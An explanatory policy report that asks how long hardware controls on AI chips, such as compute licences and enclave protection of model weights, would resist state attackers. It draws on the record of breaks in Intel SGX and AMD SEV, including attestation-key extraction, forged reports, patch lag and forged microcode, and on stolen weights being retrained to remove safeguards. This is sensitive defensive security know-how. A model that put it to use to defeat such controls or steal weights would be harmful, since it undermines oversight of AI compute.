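# How long hardware controls on AI chips would hold against state-level attackers

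## The controls, the attackers and what it means for a control to hold

Hardware controls on AI chips are features of a chip, or of the server around it, that report on, prove or restrict what the chip does. Writers on AI policy call them hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds: signed records of the work a chip has done, limits on how many chips may work together, checks on where a chip is, and licences without which a chip slows down or stops. Some would need new chips. Others could be added by updating the firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, because current chips already have many of the necessary security features.

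The appeal of hardware controls is clearest with export rules. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to some countries, but smugglers move the chips anyway. A chip that enforced the rule itself would keep doing so after the sale, wherever it ended up. But the party it constrains would also have possession of the chip, so the control would be useful only for as long as it withstood that party's attempts to remove it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), states that such mechanisms are useful only if they keep working while adversaries try to get round them.

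A control does not have to hold forever. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is used for about three years, or that buyers move to a new generation about every two. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again, and a control that holds for four years after sale will have lasted for most of the time it was needed. If a control fails in the first year, many chips will remain in use without it unless the maker can repair them remotely.

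### Limiting computation and keeping weights secret

A compute limit restricts how much computing, or what kind, a chip will do without permission. Suppose a company buys a thousand AI chips in a country where smuggling is common. Each chip runs at full speed only while it has a current licence, a small signed file from a regulator. The licence covers a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. If the chips disappear, the regulator stops issuing licences for them and doesn't need to find them.

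This scheme is called offline licensing, and O'Gara and colleagues break it into three parts. A meter on the chip counts a proxy for the amount of computing, such as clock cycles. The licence sets how much the owner may use. A throttle cuts performance when the allowance runs out. The regulator signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. A device number ties the licence to one chip, and a serial number that only increases stops the owner from reusing an old licence.

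Intel already sells processors with a similar control, which unlocks functions when customers buy a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version for AI chips that makers could deliver through firmware, potentially within a year, on chips that have certain fairly common security features. The cryptography is easy, but it is less clear whether the meter, the stored key and the throttle would withstand attack by an owner with a laboratory.

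The other use of these controls is to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which contain nearly everything of value in it. For example, a hospital might want to use a commercial AI model but not be allowed to let patient records leave the building. The developer could send the weights in encrypted form to the hospital's own servers, where only a protected chip could decrypt them. Staff could then query the model but not copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of arrangement among the uses that would let developers run closed models on hardware they do not own.

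The case for secrecy is partly about cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief could run a stolen copy for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief could also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, which takes relatively few examples, according to Gekker and colleagues.

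The two jobs face different adversaries. Under a compute limit, the adversary is the chip's owner. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that here the users could be the attackers. An owner holds the chip lawfully, has as much time as the attack needs, and can ruin a few chips while practicing. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to defeat the mechanism, which could be an ordinary company trying to evade a regulation or a government.

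Under weight protection, the adversary is a thief or a hostile host. The host is whoever operates the machine on which the model runs, and might be a cloud company, a customer, or an intruder who has taken over either one's systems. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes a way to certify properties of large models, assumes a typical adversary of this kind, who controls the host machine and can read or alter everything outside the protected area but does not physically attack the hardware. Physical attacks are commonly excluded because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, designers built these protections against attacks by software, and the industry has accepted weaker physical resistance in exchange for speed. Cloud services compensate by having a reputable operator guard the building, which protects against outside thieves but not against a host who wants to steal the weights.

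The jobs also differ in how much an attacker has to achieve. An attacker stealing weights needs to succeed on only one machine, since nobody can recall a copy. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that training a leading model typically takes more than 100,000 high-end chips, so an owner who frees a dozen chips from their licences gains very little. But a few compromised devices could sometimes be enough, for example to defeat a limit on cluster size by linking clusters that are supposed to be separate.

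### How a server proves itself to a distant party

Both jobs rely on much the same mechanisms, which the hospital's server can illustrate. Suppose the server contains an Intel processor and several of Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), the combination that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examines.

An enclave is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator. The broader term is trusted execution environment, and vendors market it as confidential computing, a way to process data that the host cannot read. Kisand and Randmets (2025), in *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, explain that the older of Intel's two versions, SGX, protects part of one application, while the newer, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, a complete simulated computer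 with its own operating system. TDX is easier to use, but it puts far more code inside the protected area, which leaves more places for a mistake.

When the hospital's server starts, the processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never has. The GPUs start in their own confidential mode. Encryption also covers the links between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. Even if all of this works, the developer is in another city and has to trust the hospital's claim that it does.

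With attestation, the developer can check a signature instead of relying on that word. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a short number that would change if anyone changed the code. It signs the fingerprint with its attestation key, a secret the chip holds for this purpose. A chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check it. The processor and the GPU each supply a signed report of this kind. Kisand and Randmets explain that the developer learns from the processor's report which program is running, that nobody has tampered with it, which version of the hardware it runs on, and which security patches the machine has.

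If the reports match what the developer expects, the GPU releases the keys for an encrypted session. The developer can then send the key that unlocks the weights. The design protects the weights while they are in use, on the processor, in GPU memory and on every link between the two.

This whole sequence depends on the attestation key. Anyone who extracts one can sign a false report, and the developer will accept it as valid even though the machine protects nothing. Kisand and Randmets warn that if SGX's internal keys leak, all of its guarantees can fail in extreme cases, and that an attacker with stolen keys can forge messages undetectably. Compute limits that depend on signed reports have the same weakness. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of location checks, where an owner who could read a chip's private key could have a second chip somewhere else answer in its place. The history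 of broken enclaves is therefore relevant to licences and meters as well as to secret weights.

The scheme also assumes that Intel and Nvidia are honest and that nobody has compromised them. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the insides of Intel's processors are almost completely opaque to them, as Kisand and Randmets note.

When researchers find a flaw in the processor, Intel can often repair it by updating the microcode, the processor's internal instructions. Such updates have dealt with many of the flaws in SGX, but a hostile host has no reason to install them. Because the attestation report includes the machine's patch level, the vendor can respond by raising the minimum level that counts as sound. Unpatched machines then fail the check, and the developer sends them nothing. This process is trust recovery, which Intel calls TCB recovery after the "trusted computing base", the set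 of parts that have to work correctly for the protection to work.

Trust recovery is a strength of these systems, and few older kinds of lock had anything like it. But a fix reaches a given machine only some time after the flaw is disclosed (the patch lag), and some flaws are in circuitry that microcode cannot change. Recovery also cannot retrieve weights that a thief has already copied.

Compute limits also require a way to make owners install patches, since an owner already has the chip and may want nothing further from the vendor. CNAS proposes a security module that would block the chip unless its firmware and licence were both up to date. This would work against an owner who has found a flaw elsewhere in the chip, but an owner who has defeated the module itself could ignore the update.

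### The attackers, from hobbyists to top-priority state operations

RAND made the loose phrase "state-level attacker" more precise by sorting attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

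| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers taking opportunities |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
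| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Standard operations of leading state groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so one country can mount attacks at several of them. A state-level attacker is one at OC4 or OC5. Both have state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications, and both include people who recruit informants or enter buildings as well as people who write code. An OC4 operation lasts one year and has a tenth of the staff and a hundredth of the budget of an OC5 operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful that matter most to them. If an OC4 team can defeat a chip control, these countries would therefore do so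 routinely. An attack that needs an OC5 team would have to compete with a government's other priorities, though advanced AI may well rank near the top.

RAND presents the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and the experts it consulted agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels. States reuse the tools they build, so one more attack can cost far less than developing the method. The budgets therefore don't show what an attack would cost from scratch. The levels also specify team sizes, and Gekker and colleagues write that AI's expanding abilities help attackers find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. If so, a team of 100 today may do what took more people when RAND drew up the levels.

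A larger difficulty is that RAND had theft in mind, mostly by a foreign state that has to get into someone else's systems undetected. A state that wants to remove a compute limit from chips it owns can work in its own laboratory, without evading guards or alarms. The RAND levels therefore probably understate what this attacker can do with a given budget.

They also leave out how much the attacker minds being caught. CNAS covers this with three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend much more but still want to stay hidden, as a government might if it planned to cheat on a treaty it had signed. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who knows. The same OC5 team could appear in either of the last two settings, and some protections that would restrain it in the covert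 setting would be useless in the open one.

### Four meanings of "hold"

Saying that a protection has held can mean at least four things, and the same chip's protection can hold in one sense and fail in another.

**No public break** means that nobody has published a demonstration that the protection's main promise fails on a current, fully patched device. The first such publication is the first public break, and its date allows comparisons between products. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The time from a product's launch to its first public break is therefore an upper limit on how long the product stayed unbroken, and the true figure may be much shorter. A product may also go a long time without a public break only because few researchers had the equipment, or any reason, to look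 for one.

A control can be said to hold if no state-level attacker has defeated it, in public or in secret. This meaning matters most for protecting model weights, because a single successful attack is enough to steal them. It also has the least direct evidence, because people who know of a secret break have strong reasons not to disclose it. The designers' aims give some indication. Gekker and colleagues write that current enclaves "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries", so they call for a separate, purpose-built device to store weights.

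**No break cheap enough to repeat on thousands of chips.** This is the natural test for a compute limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that a state with a specialised laboratory can open and alter individual chips, but argues that doing so thousands of times is economically implausible. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the cost per chip. At $10,000 each, freeing 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, the entire budget of an OC5 operation. At $100 each it would cost $10 million, which an OC4 team could afford. (A government that had already spent billions on the chips might pay more than either sum, so the budgets are a yardstick and no ceiling.)

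Ansari's argument is persuasive for attacks that need skilled handwork on every chip. It does not cover a flaw in firmware, or a secret that many chips share, where the first break may take substantial resources but repeating it on other chips takes very few. Ansari thinks the more serious state threat lies in the supply chain, where a backdoor planted during design or manufacture would affect a whole production run.

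A control can be said to hold if **every break is detected**, even if it doesn't prevent the break. Engineers distinguish tamper evidence, where opening a device leaves marks an inspector can find, from tamper response, where the device destroys its secrets when someone opens it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to make cheating detectable rather than impossible. CNAS also thinks that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible.

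Evidence of tampering deters a government that fears exposure and will admit inspectors, but not one that no longer cares about being caught. It also covers only attacks that leave a physical trace, and exploiting a software flaw or forging an attestation may not leave one. Discovering that a compute limit has been bypassed still allows a response, such as ending further sales or withholding licences from chips that still need them. Discovering that model weights have been stolen comes too late to protect that model, though it may help protect the next one.

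## Intel SGX: ten years of breaks, patches and withdrawal

Intel launched Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its Skylake processors. Researchers have publicly attacked it more or less continuously since then, usually assuming an attacker much like the ones that controls on AI chips would face. According to *SoK*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues of the attacks and Intel's repairs, SGX trusts only the processor, its microcode and a few enclaves that Intel wrote and signed. It treats everything else on the machine as potentially hostile, including the operating system and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

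The quoting enclave, one of Intel's own, holds the attestation key and signs reports for all the other enclaves. In the original scheme, whoever received a report forwarded it to Intel's attestation service, which checked the signature and returned a verdict such as "trusted" or "out of date". To protect customers' privacy, Intel used group signatures, which let the service confirm that a genuine processor from a certain group had signed, but not which one. So if a key leaked, nobody could trace reports forged with it to the machine it came from.

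### Early leaks, 2015 to 2017

The earliest attacks targeted individual programs rather than the attestation keys. SGX encrypts the contents of an enclave's memory, but Kisand and Randmets point out that it does not hide which locations the enclave reads and writes. Between 2015 and 2017, several teams showed that a hostile operating system could infer secrets from this access pattern.

These leaks worked only where a program's use of memory depended on the secret. A careful programmer can avoid that in cryptographic code by making it follow the same path whatever the key is. Van Schaik and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved for general-purpose programs, and as mostly the developer's responsibility, since Intel cannot fix it with a patch.

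### The attestation keys leak in 2018

The attacks of 2018 were more serious because they used flaws in how the processor itself saves time. A modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but traces stay in the cache, a small and fast memory, where other software can detect them. Two flaws of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, had become public in January 2018, and developers were wondering whether SGX was exposed too.

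At the end of February 2018, six researchers at Ohio State University reported that SGX was vulnerable to Spectre. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *SGXPECTRE Attacks*, showed that someone who controlled the operating system could read an enclave's memory and its registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. The Register covered the paper that week in *Spectre haunts Intel's SGX defense* (2018). The first version did not mention stolen attestation keys. In a later version, Chen and colleagues reported extracting these keys from Intel's own quoting enclave, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Ecosyste.ms' *SgxPectre Attacks*, an indexed copy of the team's project page, dates that version to June 2018.

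SgxPectre was in print about two months before Foreshadow, the better-known attack, which became public on 14 August. But two teams had found Foreshadow independently, and one of them, at KU Leuven in Belgium, had notified Intel on 3 January, eight weeks before the first SgxPectre paper (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, *Foreshadow*, 2018). Nobody has published the date when either group first obtained a key. Chen and colleagues claim only to be "one of the first" in the conference version of their SgxPectre paper.

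It is less clear which of these attacks was SGX's first public break, because a break must work on a current, fully patched device. By June, Intel had released microcode that stopped SgxPectre, and its attestation service was flagging machines without it. Foreshadow got past the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, but Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) states that Intel had already released microcode against it with an earlier advisory, which dates from May. Researchers who cooperate with a vendor usually wait to publish until a fix is ready, so a strict reading of the requirement would exclude many of the breaks that matter. It seems fairer to ask whether the attack worked on a fully patched machine when the vendor learned of it. By that test, the first public break came in 2018, about three years after launch.

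Foreshadow did more damage than SgxPectre, which needed certain vulnerable patterns in the enclave's code. Those patterns were common in the standard developer kits, but programmers could in principle remove them. Foreshadow worked even on flawless code and when the enclave was not running. Van Bulck and colleagues used the stolen keys to convince a remote party that a genuine enclave was at work, when the code was running outside SGX under their control. According to their conference paper, the keys they extracted affected millions of devices. They also thought a victim was unlikely to notice the attack, because it leaves no traces in typical log files, so SGX also failed in 2018 by the standard of detecting every break.

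Intel responded with trust recovery. The new microcode raised the processor's security version number, and Intel says this gave the enclaves on each machine new attestation keys and new sealing keys (which enclaves use to encrypt data for storage). The attestation service would then mark any report produced with keys stolen before the update as outdated.

Intel could not fully fix one weakness on machines that used hyperthreading, a feature that lets two programs share a processor core. It therefore made attestation reports show whether hyperthreading was on and left each verifier to decide whether to accept the risk.

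### From Plundervolt to Downfall

Another four prominent breaks followed over the next five years. The table lists them with the two from 2018. Most of the dates of fixes come from Van Schaik and colleagues.

| Break | Access needed | What the attacker obtained | When Intel knew | Publication | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SgxPectre | Control of the operating system | Enclave memory, then attestation keys | Before publication | February and June 2018 | Microcode by June 2018 |
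| Foreshadow | Software on the machine, not always with full control | Enclave memory, sealing keys, attestation keys | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | Microcode in May 2018 |
| Plundervolt | Privileged software | Encryption keys in use inside an enclave | June 2019 | 10 December 2019 | Firmware at publication |
| SGAxe | Software on the machine | Attestation keys | By January 2020 | June 2020 | Microcode in the second quarter of 2020 |
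| ÆPIC Leak | Administrator-level control | Enclave data, encryption keys, attestation keys | 5 December 2021 | 9 August 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2022 |
| Downfall | Software on the machine | Data in vector registers, which often handle encryption keys | 24 August 2022 | August 2023 | Third quarter of 2023, except on the oldest chips |

Plundervolt, an attack discovered by six researchers at universities in Britain, Austria and Belgium, used the processor's voltage controls to cause errors in an enclave's calculations. The Hacker News (2019) quotes them as saying they needed only a couple of minutes to recover a full encryption key. They reported the flaw to Intel six months before it became public, according to SecurityWeek's *Plundervolt Attack Uses Voltage to Steal Data From Intel Chips*. Tech Monitor reported that the fix disabled the software interface for lowering the voltage.

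Plundervolt did not break attestation, though a risk analysis of SGX on the security site defuse.ca judged it plausible that a well-engineered version could have. In 2021 another group's attack, VoltPillager, got similar results by controlling the voltage with external hardware. Intel issued no fix for VoltPillager because it counts physical attacks of this kind as outside what SGX promises, but a state that owns the machine could still use them.

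SGAxe meets even the strictest definition of a public break. Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin showed in *SGAxe* that CacheOut, another flaw in the handling of cached data, let them extract attestation keys even with all of Intel's countermeasures switched on. The machine was fully updated, and The Hacker News (2020) noted that Intel's attestation server trusted it. By then Intel had spent more than two years patching flaws of this kind. The defuse.ca analysis took CacheOut as a sign that the understanding of such bugs, and the ability to fix them, were still immature.

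ÆPIC Leak got the processor to return leftover data that it should have cleared, so the attacker did not have to infer anything from timing or other side channels, as in earlier attacks. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022), in *ÆPIC Leak*, extracted attestation keys within a few seconds. SecurityWeek reported that Intel rated the attack as medium severity, perhaps because it required high privileges and mattered only to people who used SGX. That rating offers little reassurance to someone who relies on an enclave to restrain the machine's owner, since the owner has high privileges from the start.

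ÆPIC Leak also shows the risk of relying on new generations of hardware. It affected recent designs such as Ice Lake, from around 2021, which had been immune to Foreshadow and CacheOut. It affected none of the six older designs in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues. The new generation did force attackers to start again, as O'Gara and colleagues assume for AI chips, but it also introduced a flaw at least as bad for attestation as the earlier ones.

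Downfall, by contrast, was a flaw that survived from one generation to the next. It affected Intel processors from the sixth generation to the eleventh, according to Tom's Hardware. The sixth, Skylake, was the first with SGX. Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel in August 2022 (*Downfall*, 2023), when it had been in products for about seven years. It is not publicly known whether anyone found it sooner. Intel then kept it under embargo for almost a year while it prepared a fix. Van Schaik and colleagues list no fix for Skylake, because support for those chips had ended.

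None of these attacks on SGX needed a state's resources. Six people worked on SgxPectre and six on Plundervolt, two independent teams totalling ten people found Foreshadow, and one researcher found Downfall. The equipment was ordinary; the Ohio State group tested SgxPectre on a Lenovo laptop. By headcount and equipment, these operations were at RAND's OC3 level or below, though such academic specialists are scarce and had often spent years on related problems. An OC4 team would be far larger and would have no reason to tell Intel what it found.

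### Why fixes took so long to reach machines

Processors do not store microcode updates permanently, so the computer must reload them each time it starts. The operating system can do this, and Microsoft distributes microcode through Windows. But on the original version of SGX, the processor derives its keys before the operating system loads, using the version number of the microcode present at that moment. A later update can mitigate the flaw but cannot change the version number used for the keys, so the machine continues to fail attestation. SGX is also designed to protect against a hostile operating system, so Intel could hardly rely on the operating system to install security patches. The update therefore had to come through the BIOS, from the company that made the computer or its motherboard.

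Those companies have good reasons to be slow. A faulty BIOS update can leave a computer unable to start, so they vet each update separately for each product. Installation is often manual, and customers are usually advised to update the BIOS only when they have to.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by downloading every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers (ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI) and searching the files for microcode. They found roughly 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix, on a particular device, one of six known flaws that broke attestation. The flaws, including Foreshadow and CacheOut, had become public between May 2018 and November 2020. For each device, the researchers counted the days from when the flaw was disclosed to when the fix appeared.

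The median patch lag ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and was 52 days at the median manufacturer. Some products had a patch before the flaw was public, while others waited many months.

The true delays were probably longer. The calculation assumes that every product that could get a patch had one by the end of the survey, so it leaves out devices that never got one. Manufacturers sometimes delete old updates, and the researchers had to trust the upload dates. More importantly, they measured when a patch became available but could not see when customers installed it, and they suspect that many never did. For a typical machine, 52 days is therefore closer to a minimum than to an average.

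Flaws in ordinary software are fixed much faster. Van Schaik and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 78.8 percent of software flaws had a fix by the day they became public. Microsoft shipped Windows updates for three of the six SGX flaws within a week, and for the last two after 83 days. Most machines could have recovered sooner if attestation had accepted microcode from the operating system.

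The researchers also compared Intel with AMD, using a different measure. For every microcode update, security-related or not, they counted the days from its first appearance in any BIOS to its arrival on each product. The median was 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD.

| | Median delay, Intel microcode | Median delay, AMD microcode |
|---|---|---|
| All six manufacturers | 61 days | 98 days |
| Fastest | 37 days (HP and MSI) | just over 70 days (MSI) |
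| Slowest | 329 days (Lenovo) | 1,043 days (Lenovo) |

Dell's median for AMD was 477 days. The researchers suspect that their method inflated Lenovo's AMD figure, and they offer no explanation for the gap between the two chipmakers. Security fixes did travel faster than microcode in general. (The slides for a talk on the same research, Genkin and Garman's *SGX.Fail*, attach the range of 37 to 329 days to SGX flaws, but in the paper it describes all Intel microcode.)

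A patch also does little for attestation until someone rejects the machines that lack it. ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022. Two months later, van Schaik and colleagues found that Intel's service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete trust recovery for machines on the older attestation scheme by 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure. It brought the date forward only after the researchers contacted it, to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

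*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the SGX.Fail project's website, stresses that those machines were exposed in the meantime, because the attack was known, it completely compromised the signing keys, and the code for it was freely available. Intel's service would not have warned anyone relying on a "trusted" verdict that it had become worthless for these processors.

Rejecting unpatched machines at once would have cut off customers whose manufacturers had not yet released a BIOS update, so Intel had a reason to wait. Genkin and Garman describe a constant tension between services that need quick recovery and services that need months to prepare, all of which must follow the single timetable of one attestation service.

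### PowerDVD and the Secret Network

Companies that built products on SGX faced the same choice between turning away customers with unpatched machines and continuing to trust machines with known vulnerabilities. Van Schaik and colleagues broke the protection of two of these products.

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, and it used SGX to hide the keys that decrypt the films. CyberLink could not expect ordinary customers to update their BIOS before watching a film, so it accepted machines that Intel's service had marked as out of date.

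That decision made nearly every published SGX flaw, however old, useful against PowerDVD. The researchers used Foreshadow, which Intel had patched in 2018, on an unpatched Skylake processor and obtained working disc keys from CyberLink's own server. They could then play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer with no SGX support, and CyberLink could not tell their software from a genuine enclave.

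SGX.Fail expected CyberLink to keep trusting unpatched machines even after learning of the break. It recommended limiting the damage by dividing customers into small groups with different keys, tracing any pirated film to a group, and revoking that group's key for future discs. This protects later releases but not films already leaked.

The Secret Network is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. In September 2020 it launched a service that promised to keep users' transactions private, and by October 2022 its tokens had a total market value of about $150 million. Every participating computer held the same master secret inside an SGX enclave, and that secret had never changed, so anyone who extracted it from one machine could decrypt every private transaction since the launch.

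Unlike CyberLink, the network checked that new machines were secure against known flaws, but it made the mistake of relying on Intel's verdict, which was out of date for the months after ÆPIC Leak. Part of its community also believed the flaw did not affect the kind of server the network required. The researchers bought an affected server, registered it in the normal way and recovered the master secret. Genkin and Garman put the cost of registering at less than a dollar, and SGX.Fail notes that affected PCs were inexpensive and easy to find. To protect users, the team decrypted only its own transactions on the live network.

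The researchers told the developers on 1 October 2022, and on 4 October the network stopped accepting any new machines. It began to readmit unaffected types of processor on 2 November. For about four weeks it was on the other side of the dilemma, because nobody could join, even with secure hardware. The network later replaced the master secret to protect new transactions.

Nothing could protect the old ones. The developers estimated that 4 percent of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but this figure excludes anyone who deliberately avoided leaving a record. Anyone who had registered an affected machine before the freeze could also extract the secret later. The damage was limited because the network's designers had ensured that a broken enclave would expose private data but generally not let anyone steal funds.

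Protecting model weights resembles the Secret Network case more closely, because a single theft is enough to defeat the protection, while a compute limit is closer to the PowerDVD case. A regulator could refuse licences to unpatched AI chips, but that would stop the work of honest firms whose suppliers were late with an update.

Van Schaik and colleagues conclude that fundamental problems in SGX's design make it difficult to protect high-value secrets with it. SGX.Fail does not advise against all use of SGX, but recommends treating it as one layer that makes an attack harder, and having a plan ready for the next break.

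### What Intel repaired and what it withdrew

Intel has been better at repairing SGX flaws than at preventing them. In the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, every flaw that Intel accepted as within SGX's scope received a microcode fix, except Downfall on Skylake. The fixes for Foreshadow, Plundervolt and Downfall were ready when the flaws were published or soon after. Kisand and Randmets write that attacking SGX successfully takes fairly advanced techniques, although automated tools for exploiting some of its flaws are already in circulation.

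Intel also fixed part of the BIOS problem. On platforms that use its newer attestation scheme, an operating system can now apply a microcode update and raise the security version number without waiting for the motherboard maker. This should shorten the patch lag considerably for professionally managed servers.

Intel removed SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors for personal computers. CyberLink's PowerDVD could play ultra-high-definition discs only on Windows machines with SGX, so people who bought a newer PC lost that ability. CyberLink was left supporting older machines, which had the most known flaws, and many of them could not regain trusted status as a result.

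In April 2025 Intel shut down its original attestation service, which was built on group signatures. An enclave on an older machine can still run and encrypt its memory, but it can no longer prove to a distant party that it is genuine, because the verifier depended on Intel's service to check those signatures. Developers had to move to the newer scheme, under which the verifier can check reports with a library on its own computer or use another Intel service, Intel Trust Authority. Machines that support only the old scheme cannot make this move. PowerDVD and the Secret Network both relied on the old service when van Schaik and colleagues examined them.

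These withdrawals are less alarming for AI chips than they may sound, because O'Gara and colleagues expect an AI chip to be in use for about three years. Skylake was about eight years old when it did not get the fix for Downfall, and the original attestation service closed roughly ten years after SGX's launch. Still, a licensing scheme that needs the manufacturer's servers would last only as long as the manufacturer kept them running.

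SGX continues on servers, and Intel still publishes trust-recovery guidance for supported processors with SGX or the newer TDX. Kisand and Randmets explain that earlier processors had dedicated circuitry that could detect when someone with physical access replaced the contents of memory with an older copy. Recent ones use a more general form of memory encryption, which keeps the contents confidential and guards against tampering by software but is not designed to stop some hardware attacks, including replacement with old data. Intel gave up this physical protection just as SGX was moving into data centres, and researchers with memory interposers later exploited the weaker design.

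## AMD's protected virtual machines and its microcode signing flaw

AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, designed its protection around whole virtual machines from the beginning. Its Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The hypervisor, the host's software for running virtual machines, still controls when each one runs and which memory it gets, but should not be able to read that memory. Customers can usually move existing software into such a machine without rewriting it, which was hard to do with SGX. Microsoft and Google both offer cloud machines protected by the latest version, SEV-SNP, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. If the hospital's server had an AMD processor, SEV-SNP would do the job that TDX does on the Intel one.

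### Three versions in four years

AMD announced SEV in 2016 and began selling it in June 2017, in the first generation of its EPYC server processors. This version was designed only to keep a virtual machine's memory secret. The host could not read the memory directly, but it could still tamper with the encrypted contents or rearrange them. In 2018, about a year after launch, an attack called SEVered exploited this to extract data.

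A different kind of flaw followed in June 2019. It was in SEV's cryptography and could let an attacker obtain an encryption key. AMD fixed it with new firmware, according to *Security is a Priority*, the company's index of security notices. Firmware could not fix the weakness behind SEVered, because the chips had no way to protect memory against tampering.

SEV-ES (for "encrypted state") also encrypts the processor's registers whenever a virtual machine pauses and the hypervisor takes over. AMD published the design in 2017, before the SEVered attack, and its bulletins list SEV-ES as a feature of the first EPYC chips. It closed a gap that was already visible in SEV's design but left memory open to tampering. By 2020 academic researchers had published attacks on SEV-ES too. AMD's index lists three bulletins on SEV between May and August 2021 and a fourth in May 2022.

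AMD's main response to SEVered was SEV-SNP ("secure nested paging"), which it announced in 2020 and shipped in March 2021 with the third EPYC generation. Under SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a table of who owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from altering pages that belong to a protected machine. The Hacker News (2025) describes SEV-SNP as creating an isolated environment that guards against attacks by the hypervisor.

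| Version | On sale | What it added | First public break | Time from sale to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV | June 2017 | Encrypted memory | SEVered, 2018 | About one year |
| SEV-ES | 2017, in the same chips | Encrypted registers | 2020 | About three years |
| SEV-SNP | March 2021 | Protection of memory against tampering | CacheWarp, November 2023 | Two years and eight months |

The three years for SEV-ES flatter it, since mainstream software barely supported the feature until late 2020 and researchers had little to attack.

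CacheWarp became public on 14 November 2023. Unmitigated Risk calls it the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. The attack required control of the hypervisor and let the attacker break into an encrypted virtual machine and gain full privileges there. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and thanked eight researchers, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany.

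The repair went well for customers with SEV-SNP. AMD supplied microcode that operators could load on a running server, expected no loss of speed, and published the version numbers that a patched machine should show in its attestation reports. Three weeks later, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had both installed it, according to *Vulnerability* (2023), a notice from Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. That is faster than the typical wait for a BIOS update in the SGX record, but these are two of the best-run fleets in the world.

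AMD offered no fix for first- and second-generation chips, explaining that SEV and SEV-ES "are not designed to protect guest VM memory integrity". The fourth generation, which was already on sale, did not have the flaw.

### An update channel that accepted forgeries

Most of the repairs described so far came as microcode, so a processor must be able to distinguish the vendor's updates from anyone else's. AMD uses a private key to sign a short fingerprint of each update, computed with a hash function, and the chip checks the signature before accepting the update. If a weakness in the hash function lets someone produce a different update with the same fingerprint, the chip will accept that update as AMD's.

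In September 2024, five Google researchers told AMD about the flaw in its microcode signing. They had forged signatures for microcode of their choice, and AMD processors loaded it. When the flaw became public as CVE-2024-56161, The Hacker News reported that Google attributed it to an insecure hash function.

An attacker needs administrator privileges outside the protected virtual machine, which whoever runs the server already has. SEV relies on some of the instructions that microcode controls, so AMD warned that a protected machine could lose its secrecy and its protection against tampering. All three versions of SEV were vulnerable.

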